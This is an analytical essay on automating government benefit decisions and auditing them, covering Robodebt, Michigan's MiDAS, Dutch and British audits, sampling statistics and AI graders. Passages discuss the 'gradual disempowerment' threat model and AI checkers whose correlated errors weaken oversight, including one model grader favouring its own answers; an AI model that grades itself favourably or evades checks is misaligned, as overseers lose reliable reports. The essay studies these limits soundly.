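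In April 2026 the UAE announced that it would move half of its government sectors and services to AI agents within two years. Its prime minister said this was "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office. The first agents, launched in May, have a more modest role, helping staff with tax audits, purchasing, customer enquiries and technical support, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026).

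The UAE government says it isn't replacing people. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports that the minister of cabinet affairs said agents make staff more capable, and that his ministry plans to move 75% of its own work to agents. The government plans to train 80,000 employees and has enlisted nine technology companies to help, according to Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. These companies can teach a tax auditor how an agent works, but she has to learn what a false invoice looks like by doing audits.

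The former UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos and the former Slovenian minister Emilija Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They expect agents to repeat the harms of Robodebt on a larger scale, because one fault can affect thousands of people and a long chain of automated steps makes the cause hard to trace. Their examples from other countries are real, but their claims about the UAE are forecasts, as is the government's promise of better services. A target of half could mean that agents draft letters for officials or decide claims, which would have very different effects on what staff know in ten years.

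### Putting people back

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more social workers and face-to-face help, and genuine consultation with frontline staff about new programmes. It also recommended that senior executives at Services Australia, the department's successor, spend time in frontline jobs, and that the government consider an internal college for staff. Later in 2023, the government announced 3,000 more staff for the agency at a cost of A$228 million, or about A$76,000 each. They were mainly meant to shorten telephone queues and reduce a backlog of claims, so the sum is a poor guide to what restoring the old income checks would cost.

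The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings in the United States, had asked hundreds of former employees to return after about seven months. The agency had been paying them throughout, and had also paid to stay in some buildings whose leases it had planned to end. These were staff cuts rather than a failed attempt at automation, but they show that the mistakes an institution makes without its staff can cost more than their salaries.

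The Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer service jobs after it introduced an AI voice bot, but reversed the decision in August 2025. The bank had claimed that the bot reduced calls, while the union said that calls were rising and team leaders had to answer phones. The bank could reverse the decision easily because it did so within weeks. An agency that waits five years may find that its former experts have retired, leaving nobody to train new staff.

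### The case for a smaller staff

Long-serving staff also pass on bad habits. A newcomer at the Walkerton waterworks, for example, would have learned to use too little chlorine and write down false readings. Staff may defend a procedure because they are used to it, or exaggerate how much depends on them when their jobs are at risk. Someone has to check whether an old rule still has a good reason.

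Australia's old income checks were also flawed, because officers reviewed only a small share of the mismatches. One person might have to repay money while another with a similar overpayment never heard from the department. Software that collected fortnightly pay figures from employers could have checked far more people without averaging anyone's income. Robodebt failed because of its method and its managers' conduct, and neither was an inevitable result of automation.

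Automation can also make the remaining work more expert. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson studied American occupations over four decades. When automation removed the simpler tasks from a job, wages tended to rise and fewer people did the job. Removing the expert tasks tended to lower wages and let more people enter. Wages don't measure the quality of decisions, but the results suggest that automation's effect on expertise depends on which tasks it removes.

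The agency in the staffing example could keep three of its ten caseworkers and still save seven salaries. Each would have about 293 unusual cases a year, or three quarters of a working day per case. They could spend some of that time on appeals and on teaching a beginner. But anyone who counts only cases would see those hours as waste, so they are an obvious target in the next round of cuts.

### Do institutions still listen to people they don't need?

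In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because they need people. A government depends on workers who pay taxes, officials who carry out its decisions and soldiers who follow its orders, and any of them can refuse. If AI does this work more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to adopt it, and people lose that leverage. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system does what its operator wants, and that it could become permanent.

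The same mechanism could operate in a benefits agency. Caseworkers who think a rule is cruel can speak to a journalist or resign together, whereas software applies the rule. Managers can also distance themselves from a harsh decision by attributing it to an algorithm, a practice some critics call "agency laundering", according to Healthed.

Robodebt only partly fits this argument. The department needed its staff but ignored them for years. Court cases ended the scheme, and a court's power doesn't depend on how many caseworkers an agency employs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the lawyers and judges were people too, and that AI might eventually do much of their work.

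Pensioners are a harder case for the theory, because elected governments spend a great deal on them although most no longer work. Norway's government also remains responsive to its citizens, although it earns a large share of its income from oil and gas. Many other oil states aren't responsive to theirs. This contrast suggests that elections and courts can protect people whose labour a government doesn't need, provided these institutions were strong before the money arrived. But pensioners have working children who vote, so the treatment of pensioners may not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

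AI could also help people challenge an agency's decisions. Someone who received a Robodebt notice could have asked an AI adviser to explain it, find the legal error and draft an appeal, all of which was difficult without a lawyer. This would help only if someone at the agency had to answer the appeal and could change the result.

The claim about whole societies is a prediction, and no one has yet observed a state that can do without most people's work. Researchers could test the narrower claim about agencies now. They could take similar agencies that automated, some of which kept their experts and some of which let them go, and compare how long each took to correct a fault after people began to complain.

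## What does it take to audit automated decisions?

An agency can audit automated decisions to find its software's mistakes before people complain. Auditors can check whether the system follows the law, whether its code and data are sound, and what patterns appear in its results. They can also carry out a re-decision, in which qualified people decide a sample of cases afresh and compare their answers with the software's.

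### What each kind of audit can miss

Suppose a lawyer audits the award of 20 hours of home care a week to the stroke patient who needs 35. The award passes if the law lets the agency automate it, the rules are public and the woman can appeal, even though she gets too little care. Australia's Ombudsman examined the administration of the aged care algorithm but did not test whether its results were clinically right. Even a legal audit requires some domain expertise, because someone has to know how the law's terms apply to real lives. To see what was wrong with Robodebt, an auditor had to know that benefit law counts income by the fortnight and that many claimants' earnings vary from one fortnight to the next.

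A programmer runs test cases through the software and compares the results with the written rules. This could catch a coding error like the one in Arkansas, but not a badly written rule that the software applies correctly. Faulty data can also look normal to a programmer. When an Arkansas assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, the software accepted the entry, and only someone who understood care would have seen it was misleading. Such a person can also write better test cases, because she knows which combinations of conditions are common.

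An analyst who compares awards of care hours across groups and years may notice that hours for stroke patients have fallen by a third, but she can't tell from this whether the old awards were too high or the new ones are too low. A comparison between groups also won't reveal an error that affects every group equally. Someone who knows the field has to say which groups have similar needs and which later events, such as falls, suggest that people got too little care.

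In a re-decision, a nurse does her own assessment of the woman and arrives at 35 hours. This kind of audit depends most on domain expertise because the nurse has to say what the right decision would have been. It is slow, and the nurse may be wrong. Even if she is right, she may not know why the software produced 20 hours, so a programmer still has to find the cause.

### Audits of requirements in the Netherlands

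The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the national government, had to write its own standards before it could audit algorithms, because the government had no framework of basic requirements. The Court had found in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that complex automation needed better scrutiny and quality control than ministers were providing. It developed a framework with many government organisations and used it to check nine algorithms. Some did supporting tasks, such as sending traffic fines to the right address, while others made decisions partly automatically.

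The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The Court chose the nine through a risk analysis (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022), so the failure rate can't be generalized to all government algorithms. Failing a requirement also doesn't prove that an algorithm's decisions are wrong, since an agency may have poor controls but a good formula. An agency may also document a bad formula perfectly.

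The Court also warned that withdrawing an algorithm carries risks. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. Auditors who recommend switching a system off therefore need to know whether the agency still has people who can do the work manually.

Two years later, the Court counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them and had listed only 5% in its public register of algorithms. Outside auditors can't sample a system's decisions if they don't know it exists.

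### Judging a model by its results

Amsterdam tried hard to build a fair model, Smart Check, to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate for fraud. When tests showed biased results, the city revised the model and then piloted it on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city found that the model was still neither fair nor effective and abandoned it.

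The journalists published their account in 2025, but the model had been out of use since September 2023, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. The live pilot was valuable because a model that seems fair on past applications may behave differently on new ones. Amsterdam could also drop the model easily because it did not yet depend on it. Sweden's social insurance agency was already using its fraud model and suspended it only after journalists and the data protection authority had investigated it, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

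Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published a more detailed statistical audit. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance on their first payment. A machine learning model picks out requests that may be fraudulent, and an official decides whether to pay. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), officials also receive requests from a randomly chosen control group. The officials don't see a risk rating or know which requests came from the model, which is a good safeguard against automation bias.

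For each group of claimants, DWP compared how often the model rated a request as high risk with how often officials then rejected it. If both rates were higher for a group, as they were for people aged 16 to 34, DWP took this as a sign that the model was working. But the model also referred some other age groups more often, even though officials were less likely to reject their requests. It referred foreign nationals more often than British nationals, even though officials rejected requests from both at the same rate. DWP decided to retrain the model but judged concern about discrimination to be minimal.

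The comparison treats every rejection as correct. If officials are too quick to reject young people's requests, a model that learns from those rejections will refer more young people, and both rates will be high. The audit would count the shared bias as a success. Independent experts could detect this bias by deciding a sample of the same requests again.

The result for foreign nationals is also harder to interpret than DWP suggests. Suppose the model refers 40 of 1,000 requests from foreign nationals and 20 of 1,000 from British nationals, and officials rightly reject a quarter of each. The referrals are equally accurate for both groups, but 30 honest foreign nationals are checked, compared with 15 honest British nationals. Equal accuracy and an equal burden on honest people are both reasonable standards of fairness, and the model meets only the first.

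DWP tested only one legally protected characteristic, age. Too few of the claimants the model rated high risk had answered the optional questions about the others, and those who answered might differ from those who did not. Amnesty International replied that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination", as quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. DWP was right not to draw conclusions from such incomplete data, but as a result it can't say whether the model discriminates by race or sex.

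### How many cases do auditors have to decide again?

Suppose an agency thinks that about 5% of its automated decisions are wrong and wants to know the rate to within one percentage point. The number of cases it needs in a random sample is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²,

where *p* is the expected error rate, *m* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.01, the agency needs about 1,825 cases. At 45 minutes each, they take about 1,370 hours, or more than 80% of a caseworker's working year. If two reviewers decide each case independently, they need about 2,740 hours. A margin of two points would require only 457 cases and about 340 hours with one reviewer.

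Forty-five minutes is enough to read a file but not to visit someone at home. If a nurse needs three hours for a visit, including travel, the 1,825 cases take 5,475 hours. The agency can save this time by using the file alone, but then its auditors, like the software, will miss any facts that nobody wrote down.

Auditors also learn little about small groups from this sample. If people with a rare illness make up 2% of applicants, the sample will include only about 36 of them. At an error rate of 5%, the auditors would expect about two errors among them, with a margin of roughly seven percentage points. They could not distinguish a normal error rate from one more than twice as high, so the group needs its own sample.

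In a large population, that would mean another 1,825 cases. But an agency with 44,000 cases a year has only 880 from this group, and sampling a large share of a small group reduces the sampling error. About 594 cases would therefore be enough for a margin of one point, and they would take about 445 hours. Someone also has to decide which groups to sample. A nurse may know that the survey works badly for people whose condition changes from day to day, even though the agency's records have no category for them.

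The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) regularly uses sampling to estimate how much it pays wrongly. In 2025–26 the sampled benefits made up 91% of its benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Excluding the State Pension, DWP estimated that it had overpaid 6.0% of benefit spending, or £9.7 billion. This estimate covers overpayments from any cause, including fraud, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of DWP's software.

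Even with such a large programme, people disagree about how to classify the errors. DWP sometimes blames a claimant for misreporting income from another benefit even though its own records show that income. DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million because it did not account for such income, and the National Audit Office thinks these errors are DWP's fault. An agency that blames claimants for such errors may send more warnings when it should be connecting its databases.

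About one in ten people who receive Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, get less than they are eligible for because they have not told the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that they need more help or that their condition has got worse. Neither DWP nor its auditor includes these shortfalls in the official error rate, because the law doesn't entitle people to more money until they report the change. A benefits lawyer would therefore call these payments correct, even though a nurse judging by need would call them too low. The agency has to tell its reviewers which standard to apply before they start re-deciding cases.

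### When the auditors make mistakes

Reviewers also miss errors and find fault with correct decisions. Suppose they detect 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly fault 3% of correct ones. In a sample of 1,825 cases with a true error rate of 5%, they would produce roughly these results:

| Decisions in the sample | Reviewer calls it wrong | Reviewer calls it correct |
|---|---|---|
| 91 wrong | 73 | 18 |
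| 1,734 correct | 52 | 1,682 |

The reviewers call 125 decisions wrong, so they report an error rate of 6.85%, but 52 of those decisions (more than 40%) are correct. If the agency changed all 125 as the reviewers suggested, it would fix at most 73 and make the other 52 wrong.

If the true error rate were 1%, the same reviewers would report almost 3.8%. The better the software, the more an audit exaggerates its error rate, because there are more correct decisions that reviewers can mistake for errors. Above a true error rate of about 13%, the reviewers would understate it, because they would miss more errors than they falsely reported.

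Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let *h* be the share of wrong decisions that the reviewers detect and *f* the share of correct decisions they wrongly fault. Then

true error rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*).

In the example, this gives (6.85% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%) = 5%.

The correction works only if the agency knows *h* and *f*. It can estimate them by mixing in cases that a panel of experts has already settled, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Even a small mistake in these estimates matters. If the reviewers actually fault 4% of correct decisions and the agency assumes 3%, it will calculate a true error rate of 5% when the rate is only 3.75%. The correction also widens the margin of error from 1 to about 1.5 percentage points. To get back to 1 point, the agency needs about 4,130 cases, which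 take one reviewer 3,100 hours, though it would need fewer cases with better reviewers.

### Do the reviewers agree?

If two reviewers decide every case separately, the agency can see how often they agree. Suppose both are as good as the reviewers in the example and make their mistakes independently. Each will call about 125 of the 1,825 decisions wrong. Both will call about 60 decisions wrong and 1,635 correct, so they will agree on 93% of all cases but on fewer than half of the decisions each one calls wrong.

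Most of this agreement comes from the fact that nearly every decision is correct. Two people who called 125 decisions wrong at random would agree on about 87% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is about 0.44. But kappa also depends on how common errors are. If 20% of the decisions were wrong, the same two reviewers, with the same skill, would have a kappa of about 0.63. An agency should therefore also look at how often the reviewers agree about the errors themselves. It can ask a third reviewer to settle the 130 or so cases on which they disagree, which takes about 98 more hours.

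An award of care hours is harder to audit than a yes-or-no decision. In the earlier example, nurses gave women who needed 35 hours of care an average of 35, with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose the software correctly awards 35, and auditors count an award as wrong if it differs from the nurse's by more than five hours. If the nurses' awards follow a normal distribution, auditors who rely on one nurse will wrongly fault the software about 53% of the time. If they use the average of four independent nurses, they will wrongly fault it about 21% of the time. An agency that used one nurse per case might conclude that its software was terrible when most of the variation came from the nurses.

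Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two nurses who learned from the same mistaken manual, for example, will make the same mistakes. So it helps to include someone from outside the agency and, where possible, to find out what happened afterwards to the people affected by the decisions.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, staff eventually re-examined a whole system's findings. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, software that cost about $47 million and could decide by itself that someone had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. Around the same time, the agency cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its staff.

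MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the reports differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person did not answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

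Many of Michigan's fraud accusations came from averaging wages, as in Robodebt. The state agency spread a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who had lost a job partway through seemed to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later told states not to use averages this way. Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and returned the decisions to trained staff, a year before Australia put Robodebt fully online.

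The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that by May 2017 its staff had reviewed 14,454 of about 28,000 fraud cases and overturned 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. The final results were much worse. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* (2018) that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which people had taken some part. Reviewers rejected about 70% of all these findings.

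The cases with some human involvement may have been easier or harder than the others, so we can't conclude that people halved the error rate. But having staff involved did not make up for a bad method. The process still wrongly accused 44% of the people it found guilty in these cases, which is unacceptable.

Some people whose cases the agency reversed may still have claimed the wrong amount. Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of the reversals in the May 2017 count. Staff reversed such a case unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which the agency often had trouble getting. A reversal therefore meant that the agency lacked evidence of fraud. This is the right standard, because the agency has to prove an accusation this serious. But it means the reversal rate does not measure how many people were innocent. Some of the cases the agency upheld may also be wrong, since it was reviewing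 its own work.

The agency could have found the problem much earlier with a small audit. If 85% of the automatic findings were wrong, an expert who reviewed 30 random cases would have found about 25 or 26 errors. Even allowing for the margin of error, that would have shown that at least 70% of the findings were wrong. At 45 minutes per case, the audit would have taken three working days. An agency needs thousands of hours to measure a low error rate precisely, but very few to find out that most of a system's findings are wrong. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

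### Why audits get harder after the experts leave

The agency that kept one of its ten caseworkers would struggle to do a full audit. Her year is already full, and deciding 1,825 cases would take her most of another year. A second AI system could decide them instead, but someone would have to check its answers too.

It also no longer has recent human decisions for comparison. In the first year after automation, an analyst can compare the software's awards with the ones nurses made for similar people a few months earlier. Ten years later, the law, the available services and the applicants have changed, so the old awards are a poor guide to what a nurse would decide now.

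The agency may also see outcomes only for cases that the software selected. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of that name. Suppose software scores 44,000 claims and staff investigate the 1,000 with the highest scores. They find fraud in 300, so 30% of the flagged claims are fraudulent, but the agency doesn't know how many of the other 43,000 are. If staff investigate a random sample of those and find fraud in 2%, there are about 860 more cases, and the software has caught only about a quarter of the total.

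Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed addressing this problem by using differences between decision-makers. If an agency assigns files at random, and one caseworker investigates 30% of hers while another investigates 10%, the first caseworker's results show what was in the kind of files the second left closed. Angelova and colleagues used similar differences between judges to study bail decisions. These differences disappear when the same software selects every file by one rule, so the agency has to replace them by investigating some low-scoring files at random.

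Some of the people chosen at random will have done nothing wrong, and a check may delay their money, though a small sample limits this harm. Without the sample, the agency keeps checking the kinds of people it already suspects and doesn't find out whether it should be checking others instead.

DWP has had this difficulty with its advances model. Its most senior official, Peter Schofield, told a parliamentary committee that DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). DWP instead estimates the amount of advance fraud from wider statistics, at between nothing and £60 million for 2024–25. The model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then rejected.

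DWP does have the control group, and reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding risky requests. This is useful evidence that the model does better than chance, but the ratio alone doesn't show how much fraud goes undetected. That amount would be very different if the rates were 30% and 10% than if they were 3% and 1%.

The reviewers may also have learned their standards from the software. A nurse who joins the agency after automation sees thousands of files in which stroke patients get 20 hours, and may come to think of 20 as normal and approve it when she audits. Suppose reviewers used to detect 80% of wrong decisions and fault 3% of correct ones, but their successors detect only 40% and fault 1%. If the true error rate stays at 5%, the reported rate falls from 6.85% to 2.95%. Managers would probably conclude that the software had improved, although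 only the reviewers had changed.

### Britain's test of a new model

In 2026 DWP began testing a machine learning model that helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether payments are correct. Staff still decide each review. DWP says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. But research by the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

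Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review, and write in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* that the reviews will affect millions of claimants in the coming years. A model that selected claims more accurately could spare many people an unnecessary review. To test whether its model does this, DWP could choose some claims with the model and others by its existing method, without telling reviewers which were which. If the existing method finds errors in 21% of reviews, reviewing about 1,100 claims chosen by each method would give DWP an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 26%. Reviewing a random sample of all claims would also show which errors both methods miss.

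DWP would also have to count underpayments, because a model can raise its success rate by finding more overpayments while missing underpayments. Someone who knows the benefit also has to check whether the errors matter, since a model that finds many mistakes of £2 a month may be less useful than one that finds a few large ones.

DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said that the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. The department keeps some of the selection criteria secret so that people can't use them to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but the secrecy makes independent auditors more important, because claimants can't check the criteria themselves.

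In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the government replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That description could exclude a model that sends an advance request to an official or selects a claim for review. The reply gave no referral or outcome rates for any group.

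## Can AI systems take over the checking?

Auditing 1,825 cases takes most of a caseworker's year, but a language model could check all 44,000 without tiring. If its judgments are also better than the caseworker's, her overrides will tend to make the results worse.

### Experts, AI and both together

Several medical trials support this argument. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), doctors diagnosed lung disease with and without a model's predictions. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic cases, some of them with a GPT system that combined their assessment with its own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a third trial, from 2024, with 50 physicians.

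| Task | Experts alone | Experts with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung pathology | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| Diagnostic cases in *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Diagnostic reasoning in 2024 | 74% | 76% | About 90% |

In 1,000 lung diagnoses, the model alone would get 23 wrong, while doctors who saw its predictions would get 83 wrong. The doctors would therefore have rejected a correct prediction at least 60 times. *From Tool to Teammate* provides weaker evidence, because the gap between AI alone and clinicians with AI was not statistically significant.

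*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested treatment plans as well as diagnoses. It gave 101 American generalist physicians cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested. Adding all the model's suggestions to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the suggestions alone, so the physicians knew useful things that the model had missed.

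Following the AI systems' advice could also have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly because the advice left out something the patient needed. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

These trials favour the software in one respect, because the doctor and the model worked from the same written case or image. The doctor therefore had little information that the model lacked, unlike a nurse who visits a patient at home. Better answers on written cases may also make little difference to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics in which treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant.

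Evidence on overrides in ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of these overrides were probably mistakes, but in other cases treatment may have dissolved the clot before the follow-up scan.

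An agency could also divide the cases between experts and software. The medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and his team found that a model outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays, yet showing the radiologists its output did not improve their average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports his proposal that AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest. An exploratory result in the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this idea some support, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The proposal also requires that the software's confidence be a good guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that it remains unclear whether AI that grades medical answers can recognise when it lacks a sound basis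 for a judgement.

### When two checks miss the same errors

An agency without enough experts could have a second AI system check the first. How much this helps depends on how often both miss the same errors. Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of errors. If they do so independently, 4% of errors pass both (20% × 20%). If the second check misses 60% of what the first missed, 12% pass both. An agency with 2,200 wrong decisions a year would then have 264 undetected errors instead of 88.

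*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people's mistakes would probably overlap somewhat too. But the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

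Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade others. A grader accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

Newer models are more accurate but still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On one standard test they were right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always err together. If two models have the same error rate *e* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

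*e* + *ρ* × (1 − *e*).

When *e* is 8% and *ρ* is 0.56, the overlap is about 60%, as in the agency example. If the errors were independent, it would be 8%.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. The information in *n* judges is roughly equal to that in

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent judges, which for these three models is about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6.

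Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more varied, but the weak models also make more errors. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved as a group of three.

People also share errors, but apparently fewer than AI systems do. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. This comparison somewhat favors people, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

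A less accurate person can therefore be a better second check than a more accurate model. Suppose the first check again misses 20% of errors. A nurse who independently misses 40% would let 8% of all errors through, compared with 12% for the second AI system. Her false overrides still count against her in the error inequality. She may also lose her independence if she sees the software's answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions and then saw an AI's answers. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 of their 521 correct answers to wrong ones.

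### Do AI graders agree with experts?

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' work because expert grading is slow and expensive. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski and colleagues had experts and language models compare the same pairs of answers and explain their choices. Agreement between them varied by field and type of task, and the researchers argued that experts should stay involved. *GDPval* (2025) used comparisons of professional work that each took an expert more than an hour, and reported that an automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of them, while experts agreed with each other on 71%.

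AI graders do best when experts have already specified what a good answer contains. Wu and colleagues had specialists and other physicians rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 medical cases. A language model then only had to match each plan to these ratings. Its agreement with physicians (kappa 0.80) was slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with each other (0.78). *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, similarly concludes that an expert's marking scheme for the specific task does the most to increase agreement between automatic and human grades.

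In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers could check a model's legal answers without specialist legal training because they had the official answer to each question, which already contained the expertise needed. An AI grader agreed with the human ratings 88% of the time.

Agreement is much lower when the grader has to decide what makes an answer good. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI systems to questions in their own specialties. Three of the systems then graded the same answers. The physicians and the AI graders generally agreed on the best system but ranked the others differently. The graders' rank correlations with the physicians (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) were 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20, and the correlation for a panel of models was −0.07.

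With only four systems ranked, swapping two of them changes these correlations a lot. OpenEvidence, the company whose product won, also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. GPT-5.5, the worst grader, strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, while physicians rated those answers lowest on every measure. The physicians may have undervalued GPT-5.5's answers because they were usually shorter than the others.

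Graders may also be less reliable on AI-written work, which they would have to check in an automated agency. *BenGER* (2026) tested a grader on answers to German legal problems. The grader's average mark was almost identical to that of human reviewers, but the reviewers often disagreed widely with each other. *BenGER* also compared the grader's marks with a single expert's to test whether the grader could replace a human reviewer. It passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by language models. The sample of reviewers was small, so this result is a reason to test graders on AI-written work, not proof that they generally fail on it.

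Experts also noticed things that graders missed. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* sometimes rejected a correct answer for lacking detail, while the human raters accepted it. The grader that Wu and colleagues used often counted a step as missing when it was implied but not stated in the plan. Clinicians are also better at judging cost and practicality, according to research cited in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026). A nurse, for example, would notice that a care plan requires two carers at seven in the morning in a village that has only one.

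### What is left for people

An AI grader can check 44,000 awards against a standard for good decisions, but people who know what happens to a stroke patient with 20 hours of help still have to write that standard and revise it when treatments and services change. The standard needs careful wording, because annotators often understand criteria differently from the researchers who wrote them, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out. When that happens, an AI grader can agree closely with annotators who measured the wrong thing.

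People who practise the work also have to validate the checker by deciding a sample of cases without seeing its answers. The agency can then correct the checker's results for its mistakes, as it would for human reviewers, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) recommends a similar method. The 1,825-case audit would contain only about 91 errors, so if the checker catches 80% of them, the agency would know that rate to within about eight percentage points. A second AI system can't replace this audit, because the two systems may agree by making the same mistakes.

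AI can reduce the number of cases experts have to decide, but perhaps not by much. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a grader no more capable than the system it grades can at most halve the number of expert judgements needed. A more capable grader could reduce the number further, but the agency would need expert judgements to know that the grader was more capable.

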